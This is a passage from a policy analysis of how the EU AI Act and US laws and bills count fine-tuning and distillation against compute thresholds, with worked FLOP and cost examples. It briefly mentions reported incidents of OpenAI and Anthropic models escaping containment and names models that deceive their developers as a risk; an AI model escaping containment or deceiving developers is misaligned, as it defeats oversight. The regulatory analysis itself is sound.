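A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model becomes the provider of the new version only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. It made the limit relative because the same amount of extra training data takes more compute on a larger model. In 2025 it expected few companies to exceed the limit and called the rule primarily forward-looking.

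Sometimes the company cannot find out or estimate the original compute. It then uses a third of the relevant threshold:

- about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk
- about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it does not

The substitute is nearly always stricter than the real limit, because the original model normally used more compute than the threshold it crossed. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore create extra legal work for companies that build on its model.

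The cheap training runs described earlier all fall far short of the limit:

| Modified model | Added compute (FLOP) | A third of the original (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| PocketRL's 7-billion-parameter model | about 1.1 × 10^19 | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student | 1.5 to 2.3 × 10^21 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | at most 1.4 × 10^22 | 5.5 × 10^22 |

Weibo came closest to the one-third threshold, but it added at most about 8% to the compute used to train VibeThinker's base model, about a quarter of the increase that would have made it the provider. The added compute would also have been below the substitute limit of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

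A larger budget gets nearer. At 40% of the chips' rated speed, the 500,000 chip-hours that OpenAI's imagined attacker could buy for $1 million would provide

500,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 7 × 10^23 FLOP

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took an estimated 3 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the one-third limit for modifying it is 1 to 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Reaching that limit would cost $1.4 million to $2.8 million, or $5.6 million to $11 million at the 10% of rated speed assumed earlier for reinforcement learning. For a model trained with exactly 10^25 FLOP, the limit is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly five times the compute of the $1 million run.

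Whether the million-dollar run exceeds a third of gpt-oss's original training compute depends on how efficiently OpenAI trained the model. It would if OpenAI's chips averaged less than about 28% of their rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic. If OpenAI had given no information from which to estimate the original compute, the substitute limit would apply, and the run would exceed it by a factor of about 21.

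An attacker who kept the modified model private would generally not be placing it on the European market, so they would not become a provider, however much compute the attack used. The rule matters more for lawful companies that publish modified models, such as the biotechnology start-up in METR's warning about gpt-oss.

Cursor probably became the provider of Composer 2 by modifying Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to a Cursor employee, only about a quarter of the compute came from Kimi K2.5. If that is right, Cursor added three times the original amount, which is nine times the one-third limit. Neither company has published the FLOP figures that would confirm this. But the estimate would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion, because a modifier crosses the limit once its share exceeds a quarter of the combined total, and Cursor's estimated share is about three quarters.

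### Provider of which kind of model?

Crossing the one-third limit does not in itself bring the duties for systemic risk. These depend on the model:

| Original model | Modifier adds less than a third | Modifier adds more than a third |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, no systemic risk | No provider duties for the modifier | Modifier documents its changes and the data it added; stricter duties only if the new model poses systemic risk |
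| Systemic risk | No provider duties for the modifier | Modifier must notify the Commission and meet the systemic-risk duties |

Composer 2 could be subject to the stricter duties even if Kimi K2.5 was not. The Commission counts the compute used to train any parameters that a developer starts from, so Cursor's total would include Moonshot's compute. If Moonshot supplied a quarter of the total, the total would pass 10^25 FLOP once Moonshot's share exceeded 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. At 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP per trillion tokens, Moonshot would reach that share after pre-training on about 13 trillion tokens. This is plausible, since Alibaba used about 36 trillion for Qwen3.

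The two tests can also leave no company clearly responsible for a model above the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose a model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and another company adds 2 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The second company added only 22% to the original compute, so it is not the provider under the indicative test, and the original developer did not carry out the training that crossed the threshold. The Commission could still hold the second company responsible by showing that it had significantly changed the model's capabilities or risk. It could make the same argument against a company whose cheap fine-tune made a model much more dangerous, but it would need evidence from tests.

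The one-third rule does not apply to a provider's own fine-tuning. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, even if the provider releases the result under a new name. The provider has to keep the documentation up to date, add the new compute to the model's total and, if the model poses systemic risk, continue assessing it.

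The same training can therefore have different legal consequences depending on who does it. If Alibaba had made VibeThinker-1.5B, its existing duties for the base model would have covered the new model. When OpenAI takes one of its models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and specialises it in finding software vulnerabilities, its systemic-risk duties extend to the specialised version. An outside company could do similar training without acquiring those duties, as long as it used no more than a third of the original compute. If it used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, who had the duties might depend on who controlled the model's parameters, and the Commission decides such cases individually.

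The Commission holds those who make large modifications responsible because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how so much extra training will change the risk. This implies that the provider of a systemic-risk model should anticipate smaller modifications, which is a good argument for testing open-weight models with malicious fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. However, gpt-oss was probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, so the Act's presumption would not have required OpenAI to run that test.

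### Designating a model below 10^25

The Commission can classify a general-purpose model as a systemic risk whatever its training compute. It can act on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the scientific panel of 60 independent experts. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the model's size and training data, its benchmark results, its autonomy, how readily it learns new tasks, and how many people and businesses use it. The duties begin when the Commission informs the provider. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

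Designation works better for a small model that is good at many things than for a narrow specialist. The Commission could have designated a model like R1, which used about 40% of the threshold's compute and came close to OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. But a model has to be general-purpose before the Commission can designate it, and strength in one field may not make a specialist equivalent to the most advanced models. The duties also apply only to providers, and a company that added 8% to the training compute of somebody else's model would not normally count as one.

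The Commission might instead designate the base model, since the criteria in Annex XIII include how easily a model learns new tasks. The original developer would then have to assess what others could turn the model into. But if the developer had already published the parameters, it could do little to limit the risks it found.

CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a study by the Commission's Joint Research Centre that proposes another approach, making the number of people using a model a key indicator of systemic risk. That could identify a popular small model, but it would not help with one that a few attackers had trained for themselves.

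The Commission has had the power to designate models since August 2025 but does not appear to have designated any below the compute threshold. Its announcement of the start of enforcement mentions no designation, and neither does the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (25 November 2026). The lack of any mention is only modest evidence. The list of systemic-risk models that the Act requires the Commission to publish (European Commission, *Article 52*) would be better evidence.

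Finding suitable candidates will be difficult. Providers below 10^25 FLOP don't have to notify anyone, so the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the model rules, has to find the models itself or rely on alerts and complaints. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. Some of the office's first requests for information went to OpenAI and Anthropic, about incidents in which their models had escaped containment.

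The AI Office depends on what companies tell it, even for models above the threshold. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament asked the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about compute and test results.

### Pressure to raise the threshold

Most of the political pressure has been to raise the 10^25 threshold. France and Germany wanted this in 2025 to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision.

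Part of their case is that the threshold no longer identifies the leaders. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, had assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, they warned that the 10^25 FLOP threshold might soon stop matching that assumption. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, by April 2026, tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months and the Commission still had not committed to updating it.

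The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, without reopening the whole law. The Act's article on thresholds requires it to do so "when necessary" to keep up with better algorithms and hardware, but sets no timetable. Erben and colleagues had recommended regular reviews. The EU amended other parts of the Act in July 2026 but did not change this article. The European Commission's *Article 51*, a consolidated text from 27 July, still gives the figure as 10^25, and the Commission's November account of the scientific panel's work mentions no revision. The threshold therefore appears to have been unchanged at the start of December 2026.

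There is a reasonable case for raising the threshold, because a small office could then concentrate on the few companies whose models might bring new dangers, and developers of ordinary models would avoid unnecessary tests. But a higher threshold would still not cover small specialised models, which are already below the current one. If it rose to 10^26 FLOP, VibeThinker-1.5B's training compute would be about 1/560 of the threshold.

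A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would also give no warning of an ability that first appears at that level, whereas the current threshold gives about 2.2 years by the earlier estimate. Models such as Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would no longer fall under the presumption, even though others can fine-tune them or use them to train other models.

A threshold low enough to include VibeThinker-1.5B would cover hundreds of models. In 2025 Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Even with that threshold, Weibo would not have a provider's duties under the one-third rule, because it added too little compute to Alibaba's model.

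## How American laws count fine-tuning and distillation

The EU's test for modifiers depends on how much compute they add to somebody else's model. American lawmakers have tried other methods since 2023, including a lower threshold for one scientific field, a separate threshold for fine-tuning, a running total of compute that includes later training, and a clause on distillation. At the start of December 2026, only California's SB 53, which uses the running total, was in force.

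### Executive Order 14110's line for biology

President Biden's order required developers of the largest models to tell the federal government about their training runs, protection against theft and safety test results. The threshold was generally 10^26 FLOP, but it was 10^23 FLOP for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. The Commerce Department could replace both figures with more detailed criteria.

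Biological sequences are the strings of letters that represent DNA, RNA and proteins. A model trained on them learns which sequences occur in nature and can generate new ones. This helps scientists design drugs, but it might also help someone design a toxin or alter a virus. Such models need much less compute than leading language models. EvolutionaryScale, an American company, used about 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train its protein model ESM3 in 2024. That is about ten times the biological threshold and about 1% of the general one.

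The lower threshold addresses part of the objection to compute thresholds. Training on one subject can make a model more capable in that subject than using the same compute across all subjects, so a single threshold suits neither specialised nor general models. A lower threshold limited to one field also avoids covering small models in harmless fields.

However, the order's lower threshold for biological models applied only to certain types of training data, and language models learn most of their biology from ordinary text such as textbooks, papers and laboratory protocols. OpenAI's gpt-oss took an estimated 3 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, at least 30 times the biological threshold. But OpenAI then tuned it on biology questions, not on sequences, so that threshold would not have applied, and the model was far below the general threshold.

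Adding sequences would rarely change this. A developer starting from a model trained on 18 trillion tokens of text would have to add more than 18 trillion tokens of sequences for sequences to make up most of the data. The Arc Institute, a research organisation, used only about 9 trillion letters of DNA for Evo 2, one of the largest biological models.

The order's definition of a dangerous "dual-use" model took account of fine-tuning by including models that someone could easily modify to perform well at dangerous tasks. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that one such task was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" who want to make biological or chemical weapons. But the definition excluded models with fewer than tens of billions of parameters, and until the Commerce Department wrote its criteria, only the compute thresholds determined which models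 companies had to report. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished them.

### SB 1047's separate test for fine-tunes

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have made developers assess their models' risks and put safeguards in place before release, and it would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) summarised it. Until 2027, a model could become a "covered model" in two ways:

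- A developer trained it with more than 10^26 FLOP, at a cost of over $100 million.
- A developer fine-tuned an existing covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of over $10 million.

At $2 per chip-hour and 40% of an H100's rated speed, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million and 3 × 10^25 cost about $42 million. Anyone who met either compute threshold would therefore also have met the matching cost threshold. If the price per chip-hour had fallen by more than about 30%, the $100 million threshold would have become harder to meet than the 10^26 one, and the law would no longer have covered models just above 10^26 operations.

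If somebody fine-tuned a covered model with less compute, the result was a "covered model derivative". Whoever did the fine-tuning had no developer's duties, but the original developer had to take reasonable care to prevent both its own model and the derivatives from causing critical harm. This put the duty on a company that could afford to test for misuse, and gave it a reason to find out what cheap fine-tuning could do before releasing the weights. It also made the company partly responsible for other people's changes, which it could not undo once the weights were public.

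The derivative rule applied only to models that were derived from a covered model. If someone fine-tuned a base model trained with 10^24 FLOP, neither they nor the original developer had any duties, however dangerous the resulting model was.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because of this gap. He warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered, and that focusing on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a model was used in high-risk settings.

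Later evidence partly supports the warning. One small model did well at persuasion with a larger model's help, and another did well at a single stage of a cyberattack. Neither was more dangerous overall than the frontier models of its time, and OpenAI's biology experiment gave a much less alarming result. In any case, the possibility of dangerous small models is a better reason to add a rule about them than to reject a rule about large ones.

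### SB 53's running total

A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law defines a frontier model as one designed for generality of output, adaptable to a wide range of tasks, and trained on a broad dataset using more than 10^26 operations.

SB 53's conditions on generality exclude pure biological sequence models, however much compute they use, so the law has no equivalent of the executive order's lower threshold for such models. Newsom had objected that SB 1047 overlooked small specialised models, but SB 53, which he signed, also leaves them out. An earlier version of SB 53 included some foundation models below the compute threshold. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), legislators removed these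 to address opponents' concerns.

SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run and in any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes this as cumulative compute. If a base model took 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP and $5 million of further training adds 3.6 × 10^24, the total is 1.016 × 10^26 FLOP, just above the 10^26 threshold.

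Who does the further training matters, because the law defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" at least the threshold amount of compute to do so. In the example, a company that performs both stages is a frontier developer, but a second company that performs only the last 3.6 × 10^24 operations has apparently not used enough compute to be one, even though the finished model exceeds the threshold. The running total mainly stops a developer from splitting its own work into several runs and counting each one separately.

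This makes it much harder to become responsible for a modified model in California than in Europe. Cursor probably became a provider under EU rules by adding about three times the compute used to train the base model. It would need about 520 trillion tokens to become a frontier developer under SB 53 through further pre-training of Kimi K2.5 alone.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists four ways to stay below a threshold, taken from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller trained model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging a trained model, and using more compute when the model answers. SB 53's running total can address the first three, but only if the combined training exceeds 10^26 FLOP. The total excludes compute used to answer questions, so VibeThinker-3B's procedure of answering each question 32 times would add nothing to it.

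*SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature's official analysis of the bill, describes duties to publish a safety framework, issue transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Only "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must publish the framework. Smaller frontier developers still have to issue transparency reports and report incidents. A company with no model above 10^26 FLOP has none of these duties, whatever its revenue.

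Legislators originally set the revenue figure at $100 million. They also removed a provision letting the state's attorney general adjust one of the definitions by regulation. Instead, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must consider new evidence and whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them. The department can only recommend changes, so lowering the threshold or adding one for a specialised field would require a new law.

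### New York's distillation clause

New York's RAISE Act was unusual in mentioning distillation. Under the version the legislature passed in June 2025, a model counted as a frontier model if it took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute to train. A model distilled from such a model also counted if the distillation cost over $5 million in compute.

Distillation can cost far less than $5 million. Fine-tuning DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student on R1's solutions cost an estimated $1,400 to $6,500. At the same chip price, with chips running at 40% of their rated speed, $5 million buys 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train a model of that size on about 18.5 trillion tokens. The clause would have covered a student whose whole pre-training relied on a larger model, but not one that learned a single skill from a few billion tokens.

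The Act also defined distillation as a supervised method of giving a smaller model capabilities similar or equivalent to the larger one's, so a developer could argue that a smaller model with one narrow skill did not fit the definition. The duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models, so an outside company below that threshold could distil a covered model and still have no duties.

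The clause made more sense as a rule for the largest companies. Without it, a company could train a huge model, keep it private and release a distilled version that did not count as a frontier model. The clause required the company to treat the distilled version as a frontier model too if it was expensive to make.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and in 2026 they brought it closer to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that both states now use revenue only to identify large frontier developers, which replaces New York's original test of compute spending. The Forum also describes the California and New York laws and a similar Illinois bill as following a common framework, but that does not show whether New York kept any of its wording on distillation.

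### The federal bills

Congress had not passed a frontier-AI law by December 2026, but members had put forward three main proposals. The first version of the FRONTIER Act has the most detailed definitions. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the bill, led by Jay Obernolte, and shows that the House referred it to committee on 23 July.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies SB 53's running total of training compute and its threshold almost word for word, and its definitions do not mention distillation. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains three tiers of developer. The financial tests cover the previous 36 months and include affiliates.

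| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained a model above 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Also publish and follow a risk framework, register, and pay for an annual audit |
| Very large | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Also let a licensed outside organisation assess its safeguards continuously |

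Spending on fine-tuning counts towards the second and third tiers. But a company that spent $2 billion fine-tuning models below 10^26 FLOP would not enter any tier, because every tier requires a frontier model.

The July bill would address fine-tuning by other people by regulating the original developer. Frontier developers would have to publish a new report, including risk assessments, before deploying a substantially modified model. The bill's examples of a substantial modification include releasing the weights and giving users a new way to fine-tune the model, both of which make specialisation easier. The bill also uses "substantial modification" in its rules for counting compute, which is confusing because a definition about how a model is deployed doesn't fit well there.

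The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also avoids a problem that OpenAI's researchers had raised about gpt-oss, that of comparing each new model only with earlier ones. The definition exempts information a model gives out only if people can already find it somewhere other than a foundation model. A developer therefore couldn't defend dangerous instructions by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives them too.

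A new Under Secretary of Commerce would review the thresholds at least every two years, taking account of better algorithms, but could only raise them. As better algorithms make dangerous abilities possible with less than 10^26 FLOP, Congress would have to amend the law before the Under Secretary could lower the threshold to cover them.

Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. In the same weeks two stronger proposals appeared, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican had drafted. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three:

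| Proposal | Before release | Who evaluates the model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, revised | No binding federal safety standards, though the government could block dangerous models | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR | The developer needs the government's approval | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI, discussion draft | The model must meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block it | Government evaluators inside the company |

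None of them would override stronger state laws, whereas the July version of FRONTIER aimed to replace parts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The SAFE AI draft would have evaluators test models before companies use them internally and before release. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

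Hashim and colleagues give no compute figure for any of the three. They say MONITOR's licences apply to advanced models and the SAFE AI draft's limits on development apply to frontier models. The sponsors likewise present the SAFE AI Act as a law for frontier AI that will adapt as technology changes (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

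All three proposals would let officials act on what a model can do, but the tests apply only to models the law already covers. A licence or a power to block a release therefore helps with a cheap specialised model only if the law's definition includes that model, or if the regulator can add it after learning that it is dangerous.

### Three developers under each rule

Consider three fictional companies, all paying $2 per chip-hour and running their chips at 40% of the rated speed:

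- **Alder** spends $8,000 on reinforcement learning for an open model with 3 billion parameters. This adds about 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP to a base that took 3.2 × 10^23.
- **Birch** spends $5 million on a large open model, adding 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Its base took 5 × 10^24 in one version of the example and 1.2 × 10^26 in another.
- **Cedar** spends about $3,000 on distillation. It fine-tunes an open model with 32 billion parameters on the outputs of a closed model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

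The table shows whether each company would have a developer's duties.

| Rule | Alder | Birch, smaller base | Birch, larger base | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | No | No | Unclear | No |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | No | No | No, but the base's developer would | No |
| SB 53 | No | No | Apparently not | No |
| RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| RAISE Act, as amended | No | No | Probably not | Probably not |
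| FRONTIER Act, July text | No | No | Unclear | No |

Alder's model took about 1/300 of the compute in the general threshold. This was more than three times the executive order's biological threshold, but that threshold would not apply even if Alder had tuned the model to answer questions about viruses, because the training data was text.

Cedar is not covered because its student's parameters did not come from the closed model. SB 53 and the July FRONTIER text count training applied to an earlier model, which in Cedar's case is the small open one. SB 1047's derivatives were copies of a covered model, and a student is not a copy. New York's original clause did cover distillation, but it would have applied to Cedar only if Cedar had spent more than 1,600 times as much on it.

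Whether the total training compute for Birch's model exceeds the threshold of 10^26 FLOP depends almost entirely on the base model. With the smaller base, the total is 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of the threshold. The larger base is already above the threshold before Birch starts. SB 1047 would have treated Birch's version as a derivative, because Birch did not reach the separate threshold for fine-tunes, which would have cost it about $42 million. The executive order's threshold applied to the compute used to train a model, but the order did not specify whether one company's training counted towards another's total.

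The July FRONTIER text is ambiguous in a similar way. It defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold. If all the compute that went into the model counts, Birch is a frontier developer, but so is a hobbyist who spends $100 fine-tuning the same base model, and both would have to publish risk assessments. If only each developer's own compute counts, neither has any duties.

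The second reading is more practical for routine paperwork, but it would weaken the bill's emergency power. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a *frontier developer's* use or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and no other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. If Birch were not a frontier developer, the Secretary could not use that power to stop it from releasing a dangerous version of a model that was well above the threshold.

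## Proposals to supplement or replace compute thresholds

A company that spends $8,000 specialising a small open model has no duties under any of the American laws and bills compared above, and normally none in Europe. Researchers have proposed several remedies. A useful one would alert somebody to a dangerous narrow fine-tune before it did harm, at a reasonable cost and without burdening the thousands of people who fine-tune harmless models.

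### Mending the threshold

Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the language-model company Cohere, is one of the best-known critics of compute thresholds. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper that draws on an essay by Hooker, argues that the case for thresholds relies on two unreliable steps, from compute to capability and from capability to risk.

Developers can make a model more capable without extra compute by cleaning its training data, improving its post-training or changing its architecture. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats in images, and a year later other researchers did the same with two cores and four graphics chips. Among language models, Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. The link between capability and risk is weak because risk also depends on what data a model learned from,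 how people use it and what safety training it has had. Cohere contrasts compute thresholds with medical thresholds for low birth weight, where the measurement is directly linked to the harm.

These examples show that a given amount of compute achieves more each year. They are weaker evidence that compute is unimportant at any given time, because the smaller models were also newer. Parameter count is a poor guide to training compute too, since a developer can train a small model on more data. The criticism is much stronger for individual tasks, as VibeThinker's contest scores illustrate.

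Cohere recommends using other measures alongside compute, setting clearer rules for counting it, and changing thresholds over time. Changing thresholds would not help much with cheap specialised models, because a threshold would have to rise to keep up with the frontier but fall to keep up with the shrinking amount of compute needed for a dangerous ability.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) proposes more specific fixes, one for each of the four techniques that let a developer stay below a threshold.

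| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Detectable general improvement at about 15% extra compute | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute |
| Learning from an existing model | Up to about 10 times less training compute | Cover the new model if its teacher is above the threshold, or divide the threshold by ten |
| Enlarging a trained model | 20% to 76% less training compute | Reduce the threshold to between a half and a fifth |
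| Using more compute per answer | 100 to 1,000 times more per answer replaces about 100 times the training compute | Add the equivalent training compute to the total |

The 15% figure comes from a scaling law in which a model's loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. Random variation between training runs changes the loss by about 1%, so Pistillo and Villalobos look for a fall of 2%, which requires

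(1 / 0.98)^(1 / 0.15) ≈ 1.144

times as much compute, an increase of 14.4%. They round this up to 15% to avoid false alarms. They want to exclude smaller fine-tunes because regulators could not keep track of them. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models.

A test based on average loss is badly suited to finding narrow skills. If fine-tuning reduces a model's loss by 20% on a subject that makes up 1% of the test text, the average loss falls by only about 0.2%, a tenth of the change that the 15% rule is meant to detect. Pistillo and Villalobos recognise that fine-tuning has its largest effects on narrow tasks, and they cite a method that greatly improved a model with 0.1% to 1% extra compute. VibeThinker-1.5B's post-training added at most 8% to its compute, so it would not count under the rule, and counting it would make no difference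 because the model's total compute is far below the thresholds.

The rules for models that learn from a teacher model would cover more cheap projects. If student models were subject to the same duties as a teacher above the threshold, the law would apply to Cedar, the fictional company that spent $3,000 copying a skill from a closed frontier model. But it could also apply to anyone who trained on web pages that included a few of that model's answers, so the law would have to specify how much training on a teacher's outputs counts.

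Dividing the threshold for distilled models by ten avoids this problem but covers different models. The EU's threshold would fall to 10^24 FLOP, which would cover DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student but not VibeThinker-1.5B. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) would add the teacher's entire training compute to the student's, so even a weak student of a very large teacher would face the strictest duties.

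Extra inference, the compute a model uses to answer questions, is the hardest of the four to count. Pistillo and Villalobos assume that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally uses about 10^11 operations per request. If a developer used 10^14 per request instead, they would treat the model as if it had been trained with 10^26 FLOP. In mathematics and programming, inference can replace more training, with 100,000 to a million times more inference compute standing in for 1,000 to 10,000 times the training compute.

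The baseline is much too low for a legal test, however. A model with 50 billion parameters uses about 10^11 operations to write a single token, so an ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens would be a thousand times the baseline. A regulator could choose a more realistic baseline, but would still have to decide whose inference to count. Anyone who downloads VibeThinker-3B can run it once or 32 times per question, and its developer can't control which.

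Pistillo and Villalobos meant these repairs mainly to stop developers from disguising a large training project as something smaller. The repairs are useful for that purpose and fairly cheap to enforce, since fewer than 20 organisations had trained a model above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, and fewer than 40 had passed 10^24. However, the repairs do little about a developer who needs only a few thousand dollars of extra training.

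### Triggers based on what a model can do

Leading AI companies already use capability triggers in their safety policies. Companies that signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in 2024 promised to define the level at which a severe risk would be intolerable without further safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, includes a "High" level in biology. The company tests a model before release and chooses safeguards based on the result.

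A law could likewise list dangerous abilities, name a test for each, and impose duties on the developer of any model that passed, whatever its size. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, wants Congress to have the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation write and update a definition of frontier models based on the abilities relevant to each risk. An early draft of California's SB 1047 came close to a performance test. It covered models trained with enough compute that their developers could expect them to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. But it relied on benchmarks of general performance, so a model with a single dangerous skill could have fallen outside it.

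In principle, a capability trigger fits the problem better than any other. It would cover a small model that could help make a weapon and exempt a model specialised in mathematics. But a regulator can tell them apart only by testing them. Testing every fine-tuned model would be a huge burden, and testing only some would require another rule to choose which. This is why compute thresholds serve as a first filter.

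Another difficulty is deciding what to test for. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. They want regulation to help find this out, which a law cannot do if it takes effect only after somebody has proved the danger. Their objection is stronger for new risks, such as models that deceive their developers, than for known ones, such as models that can break into well-defended computers.

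The choice of test is especially important for modified models. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, compare two ways of deciding whether fine-tuning has produced a new model. One measures the original and modified models' levels in four broad cognitive domains and adds up the differences. The other compares their answers to individual questions:

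similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would give the same answer. Suppose a model correctly answers 50 of 100 four-option questions about a dangerous subject. After fine-tuning, it answers 90 correctly, including the original 50, and repeats its old mistakes on the other ten. The two versions agree on 60% of the questions. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 / 3, or about 47%, so their similarity is only 0.25.

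Suppose the same 100 questions are part of a general test with 10,000 questions, and fine-tuning leaves the other 9,900 answers unchanged, with 70% of them correct. The similarity rises to 0.99, so the fine-tuned model looks almost identical to the old one on the general test, even though it looks like a new model when tested on the 100 questions alone.

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the broad comparison because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by their range of abilities. They acknowledge that this comparison would not count a model as new if it had improved at only a few tasks. To find dangerous specialised models, a regulator would have to compare individual answers to questions on subjects such as virology or hacking. The study sets no cut-off for either test. The European Commission (2025) says the series of studies informed its guidelines, but the guidelines' one-third rule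 uses compute, which is much easier to estimate than a change in behaviour.

Even the right test can miss an ability if testers do not use the model as effectively as possible. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that developers increasingly cannot predict what others will achieve with their models through narrow fine-tuning, better tools or more inference. In one case, a new way of combining repeated attempts let a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters match larger reasoning models such as o3-mini, so a tester who used the small model in the ordinary way would have underestimated it.

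One proposal is to test what an attacker with a given budget could get out of a model in a given time, which is more manageable than trying to find the model's absolute limit. Developers would also keep watching public leaderboards and code-sharing sites after release, and repeat the tests when somebody finds a better method. This monitoring could reveal a published specialist model such as Cantina's bug-finding model, but not one that an attacker trained and used in private.

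One objection to Goemans and colleagues is that the base model still limits the abilities anyone can add to it, so testing base models remains the best use of a regulator's time. Goemans and colleagues agree that these tests are necessary, but point out that more people become able to do harm as widely available models improve, even if the most dangerous abilities stay at the frontier.

### Regulating the company

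Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large developers as organisations. A company's duties might begin once its annual spending on AI research or computing passed a set amount. The rule would be cheap to administer because spending appears in a company's accounts and, by their estimate, only five to ten American firms develop frontier systems.

Their main example is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. OpenAI improved it through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, rather than the much larger training run many observers had expected. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and programming, although its training almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP. A rule that applied to OpenAI as a company would have covered both models.

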